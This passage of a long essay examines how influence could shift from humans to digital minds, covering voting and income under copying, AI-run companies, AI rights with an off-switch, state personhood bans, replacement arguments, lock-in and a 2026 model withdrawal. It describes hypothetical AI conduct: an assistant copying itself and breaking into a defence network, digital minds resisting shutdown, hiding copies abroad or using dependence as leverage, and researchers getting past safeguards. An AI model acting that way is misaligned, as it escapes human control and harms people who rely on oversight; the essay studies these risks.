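Giving all copies of a mind one shared vote prevents this, but it may be unfair to the copies. After ten years, one might be a nurse and another a hotel manager, with different friends and opinions about taxes, yet each would have a twenty-millionth of a neighbour's vote. The rule is also easy to evade. A sponsor could give each mind its own name, memories and personality, but train them all to agree about the one law the sponsor cared about. Officials would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as two voters.

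### Sharing a basic income

Copying causes similar trouble for public payments. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays everyone $10,000 a year, at a total cost of $1 trillion. If 900 million digital minds also qualify, the same budget provides only $1,000 per recipient. Keeping the payment at $10,000 would cost $10 trillion.

The smaller payment would also be worth far more to a digital mind. At 7 cents an hour, $1,000 covers its electricity for a year with almost $400 left over, while a person could not pay for food and rent with that amount. If electricity were the only cost, a sponsor who collected the payments would profit from every extra copy as long as the payment stayed above about $600. Hanson's contract lawyer also copied herself for profit, but the copies here would not need to find work.

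Instead, a government could pay each group what it needs to live on. Giving each person $10,000 and each digital mind $600 would cost about $1.5 trillion, much less than equal payments at the old rate. But the cost of paying digital minds would still double if their population doubled, so a guaranteed income for them needs some control on copying. The government could make whoever creates a copy pay for its upkeep, much as parents have to support their children.

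### Limits on copying, human-only votes and separate territories

Governments could limit how quickly new minds gain the vote. If copies had to wait 18 years, as most children do, the sponsor would still gain 20 million votes at once when the wait ended. A cap on growth would work better. If a country began with 100,000 digital voters and let their number grow by 1% a year, it would take more than 460 years to reach 10 million. Officials would have to detect hidden copies, and a country with strict limits might lose business to one without them.

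A simpler rule is to let only humans vote. Digital minds could still work, own property and sue, much as foreign residents do in many countries. Humans would keep formal control of the state, but digital minds could influence it through lobbying, advice and persuasion. The rule would also become harder to defend as the number of digital minds grew. A billion conscious minds living under laws made by 100 million people would have an obvious grievance, regardless of whose interests should come first. Caviola warns that they might rebel, and could use people's dependence on their work as leverage.

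Caviola suggests avoiding this problem with separate jurisdictions. People and digital minds would each govern their own territory, and could visit or work in the other's without voting there. In his boldest version, people keep the Earth and digital minds get the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds might respect the border for the same reasons that the United States does not invade Canada, but he doubts that they would always respect it if people seemed to be using vast resources very inefficiently.

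In the first decades, the harder problem would be finding territory for a digital state. Data centres stand on human land and use human power grids, so a digital state would have to sit inside a human one. Someone would also have to decide where an uploaded person belonged, since a woman who had voted in Ohio all her life might lose her vote after being uploaded.

### Counting companies instead of minds

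*How to Count AIs* addresses the counting problem without counting minds. It opens with a scenario in which an AI assistant offers to speed up a household's slow internet. When the user accepts, the assistant makes 17 copies of itself. The copies consult systems from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say whether one AI agent, eighteen or several dozen broke the law.

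Arbel and colleagues would have every such group act through an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. A secure digital certificate would prove that an action was the company's own. The AI manager could give other systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public register would list the human owners, and anyone harmed could sue the company and, in some cases, its owners.

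The certificate also gives the manager a reason to be careful about sharing control. If the manager shares full control with a system that has other goals, that system can spend the company's money, and the company may be left unable to pay for the computing power that keeps the manager running. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run companies to go bankrupt and the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals. Nobody would need to know how many minds each company contained. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to eventually require registration for any AI system that acts in public, because some would rather stay anonymous.

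Under this scheme, making 20 million copies creates no new legal persons or wealth, since all the copies draw on the same account. The scheme would be much less useful for counting voters, and Arbel and colleagues do not propose it for that. If each company had a vote, the sponsor could register 20 million companies. At $100 each, this would cost $2 billion, which a very rich sponsor might pay to control a country.

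Human ownership is also hard to reconcile with the argument about peace. An owner can take all the company's money as dividends and close it, which leaves the AI manager with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but think sensible owners might let a successful manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without this, an A-corp makes AI systems easier to sue but gives them little reason to prefer peace.

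### Rights combined with an off-switch

Several prominent people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, oppose rights for AI because they fear that people would lose the ability to switch off dangerous systems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that US law could give AI systems rights and still let people switch them off. AI-run companies raise no new difficulty, because a government can already dissolve a company. An AI system would be harder to switch off if the law recognised it as a natural person, like a human being, with a right to go on existing. Alexander and Simon do not think any current system qualifies, and do not recommend building one that would.

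The argument depends on the difference between switching a system off and destroying it. If engineers save everything that makes up the system, they can restart it later exactly as it was. Suspension therefore restricts the system's liberty temporarily but does not end its existence. Courts already allow governments to restrict people's liberty for public safety, for example by quarantining someone with a dangerous infection.

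Under this proposal, a trusted AI monitor without rights would suspend any digital person that showed signs of being dangerous. A board of people and digital minds would then review the case. The suspended mind could not speak for itself, so a representative it had chosen beforehand would argue for it. The board could restart it, order retraining or keep it off, with further reviews at fixed intervals. Storing suspended minds seems affordable, since Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

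Alexander and Simon also think a guarantee like this would make AI systems less likely to resist, because a system that expects a fair hearing and a restart has much less reason to fight than one that expects deletion. This is plausible as long as the system believes the promise. Alexander and Simon would make the government justify each extension of a suspension, because if it kept finding reasons to delay the restart, the suspension would amount to deletion.

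The most controversial part is suspending minds that have not yet done anything wrong. Courts already use risk scores for some human offenders, but those scores are disputed. If one copy of a mind is dangerous, the other copies probably have the same fault, but suspending all of them could close the hospitals and power stations that rely on them.

An off-switch is also little use against a peaceful transfer of influence, since the 20 million copies could vote and a digital investor could get rich without breaking any law.

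### The law in 2026

No US law treats an AI system as a person, and four states have ruled it out: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee this year. AI was almost an afterthought in Idaho, where legislators mainly wanted to stop environmentalists from winning legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature.

Tennessee's law concerns only machines. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in state law. It took effect as a public act on 28 April 2026, after the House voted 93 to 2 in favour, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors cited AI candidates for public office and robots that companies had appointed as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

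Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In September, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying. Ohio's bill would also stop them from owning property or managing companies, but it looks unlikely to pass this year. Trau (2026) reports in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators will probably miss their December deadline for AI rules in general.

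*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on bills in twelve states, finds that sponsors want to keep humans accountable for harm, protect children, and defend the religious belief that only humans bear the image of God. It supports some of these aims but considers the bills premature. A legislature cannot settle whether a machine is conscious, though it can decide who may own property. The law could also hold companies responsible for harm without banning every kind of legal status for AI. AI Frontiers prefers narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting, which would directly address the 20 million copies and leave other questions open.

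The bans will have little immediate effect because AI systems did not have these rights before. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons before legislators have decided the matter, which closes one of the routes that Caviola describes. The bans may not be permanent. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood eventually, partly because courts reason by analogy and companies already have many of the rights that people have.

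Companies may also offer a way round the bans. In Tennessee, for example, a company that follows an AI system's every instruction can own a warehouse, although the AI system cannot. AI Frontiers points out that the four laws do not address whether AI systems may run a corporation, which is a legal person. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that their members govern through software, and Arbel and colleagues think an AI-run company would be a modest further step.

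## Whether the transfer would be a loss

A steep fall in human influence would clearly be bad if people starved. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad if everyone lived well, partly because they disagree about whose welfare counts.

### Comfort without control

Kulveit and colleagues think the transfer would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. For example, people in 2150 who wanted to restore the Amazon rainforest might be rich by today's standards, but the decision would rest with AI systems that planned to use the land for something else.

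Hardly anyone now has much say over large public decisions. One voter among a hundred million doesn't decide what happens to a rainforest. The choices that matter most to that voter, such as whom to marry and how to spend the day, might become freer as wealth grew. But people would lose collective control, which they have used to eradicate smallpox and to fight two world wars.

Control seems more valuable as a way of correcting mistakes than as an end in itself. People without influence can't fix the arrangement if it stops keeping them comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues take a similar view of culture. They call a culture produced mostly by AI systems "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry mainly that people would be less able to stop it drifting in a harmful direction. They consider only human purposes, so their argument is incomplete if digital minds have purposes that matter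 too.

### Super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much total well-being as possible, would let a "utility monster" take everything. The monster gains more from each sacrifice than its victims lose, so the total always rises. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries because "monster" is insulting. They list nine ways to do it. Some are speculative, such as giving the beings pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, but copying, low living costs and faster thinking need only ordinary features of software.

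Copying increases the number of minds, and so the combined strength of their claims. It could also strengthen each mind's claim. If owners delete old versions whenever a better one comes out, a mind that could live for centuries might live for only a week, which looks like a serious deprivation.

If each mind needs fewer resources to live, the same resources can support more life. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

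A digital mind running a thousand times faster than a human lives through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. If it needs a thousand times as much hardware, each year of experience costs the same as before, so speed alone does not buy more experience for the same money. But speed could perhaps let an existing mind benefit from money that a person could not use, by buying a thousand more years of experience within a single year.

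*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that copying lets digital minds outweigh humans only as a group, whereas a super-beneficiary is defined as an individual. Utilitarians can ignore this difference because they add up everybody's well-being. But someone who compares claims one person at a time might refuse to let one human starve so that a million digital minds could each have a slightly nicer afternoon. The energy example is harder to resist on those grounds, because each of the ten minds gains a year of life while the human loses a month.

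### What three moral views imply

On a simple utilitarian view, people should create super-beneficiaries, give them everything, and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse this conclusion, but they think it follows from the view if everyone complies.

A person-affecting view holds that morality is about how well things go for particular people, and that nobody has a duty to create new happy people. On a strict version, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people alive now. Few philosophers fully accept the strict version, because it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. The view also favors humans only until super-beneficiaries exist, because from then on their welfare counts too.

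Rights-based views offer more lasting protection for what humans already own. On these views, giving away your own savings is generous but not required, and taking someone else's is usually wrong, however much good the money would do. But most people who believe in rights also believe in equal treatment, and giving a large digital population equal votes and benefits would shift a great deal of influence and wealth to it.

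People could openly favour humans instead, just as most states spend more on poor citizens than on much poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone tempted by this to consider how earlier claims of group privilege look today. They add that favouring one's own community might not mean favouring humans, since someone could be closer to a digital colleague of ten years than to a stranger on another continent.

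### Replacement by better successors

Derek Shiller, whose forecast of digital-mind numbers appears above, argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should eventually give way to artificial beings with better lives. He assumed that people would be able to build minds like ours in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, and that leaving out faults such as cruelty and ageing would be fairly easy.

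Shiller's argument starts from pollution. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by harming future generations far more than we gain. A cleaner energy policy would change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. The people who suffer from a hotter climate in 2200 would not have existed under the cleaner policy, so it could not have made their lives better. If polluting is still wrong, the reason must be that it leads to a worse-off population, whoever belongs to it. He thinks it follows that people should also bring about a much better-off population when that takes little sacrifice. If artificial beings live better lives on fewer resources, that population would be artificial.

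He rules out force. People could choose to have artificial children, or each human generation could be smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He also accepts that the paper may be a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion is so unacceptable that one of its assumptions must be false.

Shiller's argument is weakest on how much humans would lose. Extinction would be a serious loss for people who want grandchildren, or who hope that people will still speak Welsh in a thousand years. His argument also depends on humans using up resources that others need, and a small population uses very little. Shiller accepts that a token number of humans could remain for the sake of diversity, so his argument supports a very unequal division of resources rather than extinction.

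A milder view is that artificial successors could be good for people. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making them could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

### Emulations as descendants

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by thinking of emulations as family. Overcoming Bias' *On Disowning Descendants* compares people who recoil from his forecasts to parents considering disowning a child. In his view, a parent whose son refuses to fight in a war should ask whether patriotism is really a core value or just an opinion the parent picked up, and should look closely at the son's life before deciding. Hanson wants people to study emulations with the same patience.

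In a 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Robin Hanson rated possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of emulations, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of lasting longer. He lowered that score only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan replied that this was what he had "expected and feared". In another Econlib post, Caplan insisted that his descendants are the biological humans.

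The family comparison fits emulations better than AI systems. An emulation of a woman would have her memories and sense of humour, and might resemble her more than her great-grandchildren would. An AI system learns from what people have written, but it does not descend from any particular person. Hanson also says that most emulations would find it good to be an emulation. That is only modest reassurance, because an employer who copies only cheerful workers will have a cheerful workforce even if the work is bad.

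### Agar's case for favouring humans

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should avoid making beings whose needs would outrank their own. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), he observes that many philosophers already recognise at least three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. He sees no reason why persons should have the highest possible status. We could not say what would give a "post-person" a higher status than ours, because anyone who fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning would already be capable of it.

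Agar expects people to suffer even if post-persons treat them exactly as morality requires. At present it may be right to sacrifice an innocent person in an extreme emergency, for example to save a town from a nuclear accident, but not merely to bring others a great benefit. People do sacrifice monkeys for benefits, in painful experiments on human diseases, and the monkeys seldom receive the resulting treatments. Post-persons might have an equally good justification for experimenting on humans. Since nobody is obliged to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should not create them, so that their needs never arise.

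Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, found a gap in this reasoning. Monkeys are worse off living alongside people partly because people mistreat them, but Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. Perhaps morality would require them to compensate humans in full. Douglas also imagines an observer who can add people to a world of animals, at some cost to the animals. It is far from clear that the observer should refuse, because human lives can be rich and fulfilling. If the value of human lives can justify our existence, the value of post-persons' lives might justify theirs. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar favours ordinary persons.

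Agar could have replied by drawing on his earlier book *Humanity's End* (2010), which openly defends a kind of partiality. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) quotes its central idea, "species-relativism", which holds that experiences valuable to members of one species may have no value for members of another. A life spent proving theorems at a million times human speed might be wonderful for the mind living it and still be no substitute, from a human point of view, for friendship and family meals. This seems right, and people don't have to be the best beings in the universe to want a human future. But digital minds could use the same reasoning to prefer a digital future, so species-relativism supports humans keeping a share of influence much better than it supports them keeping all of it.

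### What competition could remove

Shiller and Hanson both assume that the successors would have lives worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described two ways competition could produce a thriving economy that contains little or nothing of value.

In the first, digital minds outsource their own thinking. Suppose a digital translator can rent a bookkeeping module for less than it costs to keep its own accounts. Later it rents modules for planning, memory and judgement. Modules that follow a common standard are easiest to combine, so they sell best, and minds organised like ours become uncompetitive. Eventually the translator may disappear, leaving only modules that trade with one another. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises part of Bostrom's later book on the subject, describes minds gradually losing their separateness in this way.

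In the second scenario, whole minds survive but do nothing except work. Humour, music, games and friendship are part of human life because the capacities for them helped our ancestors survive and find mates, but those capacities may not remain useful. For instance, if people make music partly to show off their abilities, digital minds could show theirs by letting a trusted inspector examine them, which would take fewer resources than a concert.

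Small differences in spending would eventually produce large differences in wealth. Suppose two groups of minds start with equal wealth and earn 15% a year, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on music. After a century the first group is about 4.5 times as rich as the second, and after five centuries about 1,800 times.

Bostrom thought the only reliable remedy might be what he calls a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order that could tax or forbid the most ruthless strategies. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so the remedy has its own dangers.

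His scenarios are possibilities, not forecasts. Play may help minds think. The music lovers in the example also still get richer every year, so they could keep playing as long as the others respected their property. But he shows that economic success doesn't guarantee anything worth having. A utilitarian who would gladly hand the world to super-beneficiaries has as much reason as Agar to worry about this.

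### If the successors are not conscious

If well-being consists of experiences, a being without consciousness has no well-being, and there is no utilitarian case for giving it resources. Replacing humanity with such beings would end the well-being that Shiller argues we should increase. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers give moral status to unconscious agents that have goals, but those philosophers could hardly claim that the agents enjoy anything. People would lose just as much by giving up control to unconscious beings as to conscious ones, and nobody else would gain.

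Behaviour may not settle whether a digital mind is conscious. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. People outside would think he was fluent, though he understood nothing. Searle argued that computers also process symbols without understanding them. Most philosophers of mind probably reject his conclusion, but they cannot be certain it is wrong.

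Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats this uncertainty as a bet. He argues that someone who is 80% sure that computers can be conscious should accept that uploading, if it destroys the brain, has a 20% chance of killing her. If she refuses, she misses some large improvements, but she stays alive and can still have those that leave her brain intact. *Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that a rule against anything that might cause death would forbid far too much. The reply is right that a bare possibility of death proves little, since crossing a road carries one, but a 20% chance is a much stronger reason to refuse.

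The risk is also worse for a species than for one person. Accidents crossing the road happen independently, so most people get across safely. If computers cannot be conscious, every upload fails for the same reason. The transfer of influence will continue even if this question is unresolved, because the economic pressure behind it is the same whether or not the systems feel anything.

The opposite mistake could be just as serious. If digital minds are conscious and people treat them as equipment, billions of them could be harmed.

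### A 0.01% share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies and suggest a compromise that does well on both human and utilitarian values. The table's scores for the compromise are theirs, and its zeros are simplifications.

| Policy | Value to a utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Close to 0% | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
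| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | 90% or more |

Under a compromise that leaves humans a ten-thousandth of all resources and gives super-beneficiaries the rest, utilitarians give up almost nothing, because they care about the total. Humans also give up little, because digital minds could make the economy so large that even this tiny share would pay for nearly everything people want. If the two sides instead fought over everything with even chances of winning, each could expect only about half of what it values. The compromise also gives some protection if super-beneficiaries turn out not to be conscious. In that case, giving them everything would leave nobody to enjoy the world, while the compromise would leave a human population living well.

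The human score depends on future economic growth. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is less than $2 per person, so people who agreed to that share too early would starve. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before a 0.01% share equalled everything the world produces today, which would take about 300 years at 3% growth a year.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task is keeping the bargain once super-beneficiaries exist. Faster and more capable minds would outnumber humans, who would need institutions that protected their share indefinitely. One possibility is to make sure that most digital minds want to honour the bargain and pass this wish on to the minds they design, since a single generation that failed to do so could end it.

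An agreement that looks fair in advance can look unfair to those who later have to live with it. A digital mind facing deletion for lack of electricity could point out that the power for one person's house would keep it and many others alive. Shulman and Bostrom answer that societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They think the case for the agreement is stronger if the digital minds themselves endorse it.

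That raises the question of whether people may build minds to endorse it. Many parents would be horrified by a plan to edit children's genes so that they grew up loyal to the existing order. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. A child has a natural starting point parents could leave alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An edited child might also feel torn between the added loyalty and other desires, whereas a well-designed digital mind might not. The second difference is less comforting, because a mind with no conflicting desires would also have no reason to complain about an unfair bargain.

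## Whether the transfer could be reversed

What counts as reversing the transfer depends on how much has passed to digital minds. An accounting firm that delegated only its bookkeeping reverses the transfer by again hiring a bookkeeper whose work satisfies its clients. A tax office reverses it when its officials can again overturn the software's decisions and could keep collecting taxes if the supplier withdrew the software. For a whole society, reversal means that people can again decide together what digital minds do and who receives the proceeds, even if they choose to leave most of the work to them.

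To reverse the transfer, a firm only needs to advertise a job and find someone able to do it. For a society to reverse it, its members have to notice that they have lost influence and want it back. They also need the skills to run things differently, enough power to overcome those who object, and some means of acting together. These conditions affect one another. For example, people who can no longer do a job are less likely to notice when a machine does it badly.

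### Low influence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between having little influence now and having no way to regain it. They rate present influence on a scale from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (strong). Separately, they define

*Q = the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a harmful process is under way*

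The harmful process could be the steady delegation of decisions to AI. On their definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither decades without a recovery nor a low Q, which is only a forecast, would prove this.

People in an occupied country may have almost no influence but a good chance of recovering it when the occupier leaves. Conversely, a country might still make its own decisions but have less chance of recovering that influence if it lost it (a lower Q), because the last engineers who could run its power grid without AI have retired. Statistics such as the labour share would show little sign of this.

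Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either quantity, and they describe the scale as conceptual shorthand. The distinction is still useful because Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". Establishing that would take evidence that people are losing influence and that each way of regaining it would fail.

### Dependence and lost skills

The simplest model of wages gives a rough idea of what it would cost to stop using digital workers. Suppose there are nine digital workers for every person, and capital has grown in proportion to the total workforce, so output has risen from 100 to 1,000. People then switch off all the digital workers but keep the machinery.

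| | Before digital workers | With nine per person | After switching them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 251 |
| Human wages | 60 | 60 | 151 |
| Income of those who own the capital and the digital workers | 40 | 940 | 100 |

Output falls by three-quarters but stays well above its original level, because each person now has ten times as much equipment. Wage earners gain a great deal, while owners lose almost nine-tenths of their income. A basic income funded by taxes on AI companies would shrink along with the owners' income, so many people without shares would also have reason to oppose the change.

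The model is too optimistic because it assumes that people can take over every job and that the machinery would still be useful without digital minds. If only digital minds know how to balance the power grid, switching them off could stop everything that needs electricity.

Studies of programmers and doctors have found signs that people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when AI does part of the work. How long it takes to rebuild a skill depends on how many people still have it. Suppose a tax office once had 50,000 clerks and now has 50, and each trained clerk can train four more in a year. The number of clerks grows fivefold each year, so the office is back to full strength in a little over four years. With only five clerks left, the office would need nearly a year and a half longer. With none left, somebody would have to work out the job from old manuals. AI tutors could speed up the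 training, as long as people still trusted them and kept them running.

### Rivals and owners

A country that reversed the transfer alone would fall behind. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. If one of two equal countries gave up digital workers and grew by 3% a year, the other would be about four times as large after ten years and fifteen times as large after twenty. These figures leave out the sudden fall in output when the country first gave up its digital workers. The larger country could also afford a much larger army, so even voters who wanted their influence back might decide that reversal was too dangerous.

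At home, owners could lobby against reversal and go to court. Many constitutions require a government to pay for property it takes, and the digital workers in the table bring in more than half of all income, so the compensation could be very large. Ordinary savers whose pensions depend on AI companies might side with the owners. If digital minds own property and have the right to sue, they can make the same legal claims.

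### Changed values and resistance

Reversal also depends on people wanting it. Someone who grew up with AI teachers, doctors and judges might regard a human judge much as people now regard surgery without anaesthetic. It is hard to say when this counts as a barrier. If people have tried both arrangements and prefer AI judges, others should respect that choice. The preference is weaker evidence that the arrangement is good for them if it arose because AI companies shaped what they read and whom they talked to. In either case, rising incomes would make it harder for people to notice the influence they had lost.

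Digital minds could resist a reversal peacefully by striking, lobbying or voting, or less peacefully by hiding copies of themselves abroad. Those content to serve would have no reason of their own to resist, but they would probably do so if their owners told them to. Obedient digital minds could therefore be as hard to remove as rebellious ones if their owners were determined to keep them.

### When switching off may be killing

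Once digital minds count as persons, deleting them may be killing. Engineers could avoid this by saving each mind and suspending it, as Alexander and Simon propose for dangerous systems. But suspending a billion minds that have done nothing wrong would still be seriously wrong, especially if nobody planned to restart them. Doubt about whether the minds are conscious reduces the expected harm of deleting them but doesn't eliminate it. If there were a 10% chance that a billion systems were conscious, the expected harm of deleting them all would equal that of killing 100 million people, assuming that each life mattered as much as a human one.

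People could instead keep the minds running and take back only the power to make decisions. An AI system that needs half of an H100 chip uses about $600 of electricity a year, so a billion of them would use about $600 billion, or half a percent of today's world output. Running them at a hundredth of normal speed would reduce the cost to $6 billion. The minds would still lose their jobs, and perhaps votes they had held for decades. A government that took votes from one group of recognised persons would also set a dangerous precedent for taking them from others.

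Emulations would also make a reversal harder, because a woman whose brain was destroyed in the scan has no body to return to. She may also have been a citizen, a wife and a shareholder before the scan, and could reasonably say that she is one of the people whose influence a reversal is supposed to restore.

| Barrier | How it changes with time | Which digital minds it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on digital labour | Grows as firms and public services build around it | All |
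| Lost skills | Grows, and jumps when the last trained people retire | All |
| Rivals that carry on | Grows with their lead, though a treaty could shrink it | All |
| Owners and rights-holders | Grows with their wealth and with each new right | All |
| Changed values | Grows as people with no memory of the old arrangement replace those who remember it | All |
| Resistance by the minds | Grows with their numbers and wealth, unless developers get better at controlling them | Mainly self-determining minds, including most emulations |
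| Moral claims | Jumps when law or public opinion accepts them as persons | All that may be conscious; strongest for emulations |
| No body to return to | Fixed on the day of the scan | Emulations alone |

Most of the barriers to reversal grow over time, so a reversal that is expensive after five years could be practically impossible after fifty. Time could also help in some ways, since a richer society can better afford a fall in output, and researchers may learn to check what AI systems are doing much more reliably than they can now.

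### Research on lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed study of how a state of affairs could become permanent. It defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, the loss of human influence could be locked in even while governments and technologies kept changing, provided that people regained their influence in hardly any likely future.

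In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises how Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could preserve an institution. Suppose a dominant country wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it control of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in several places. The enforcing systems may drift as they learn, so the country reloads the original AGI from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court question the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if nothing outside it intervened.

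MacAskill adds other ways a society could become harder to change. Rulers who do not age never have to hand over to a successor. Whoever designs the next generation of minds can give them the present generation's values, so a dictator would have no rebels to watch for. Digital people could edit their own beliefs so that no evidence would change them. If weapons came to favour defenders heavily, whoever held territory then could keep it indefinitely.

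A government would not need the power to do all this at the outset. MacAskill describes one that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This depends on the risk of losing power falling from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in every period, the government's chance of surviving ten periods is about 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent constitution.

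Unlike the gradual transfer, most of these mechanisms require somebody who wants to lock something in. But the gradual transfer could also lead to deliberate lock-in. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might see that its position was safe for a decade and use that time as MacAskill describes. People could also use the same technology to protect themselves, with a constitution that guaranteed their right to change the arrangement, but they would have to adopt it while they still had the power to insist on it.

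### Why institutions might stay changeable

History gives some reason to doubt lock-in. Empires, churches and constitutions that their founders meant to last forever have nearly all fallen or changed beyond recognition. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published on Cold Takes, he lists the idea among the weakest points of his own case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

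The permanent constitution also requires an AGI that keeps exactly the goals its makers gave it. If developers can't reliably build one, the AGI's goals may drift, or it may interpret the constitution in ways that nobody intended. Rivals can also disrupt a stable country from outside, and some future inventions will surprise even very capable planners.

MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't guarantee future instability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die and cannot control what their successors believe. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that past systems all needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

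This is a good reply. Another problem with relying on change to rescue people is that institutions can change constantly without giving influence back to those who lost it. Britain's economy and government changed enormously after the Industrial Revolution, but the landed aristocracy did not regain its old position. Continual change among digital minds would make a permanent constitution less likely, but it would help humans only if some of the changes favored them, and humans with few useful skills and little property would have trouble bringing such changes about.

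### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two of the world's most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. After the release, Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software.

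On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either of two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* reports that an official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

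Pressure to restore the models began within three days, when about 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend networks (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Stan adds that a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was filling the gap with its own model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. According to DW, the Commerce Secretary wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

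The case is good evidence that a government can still control one company. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, and neither model did anything to prevent it. The government could act quickly because it issued an order instead of waiting for a new law. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent process with clear rules. An order that takes effect within hours gives a great deal of power to the officials who can issue it.

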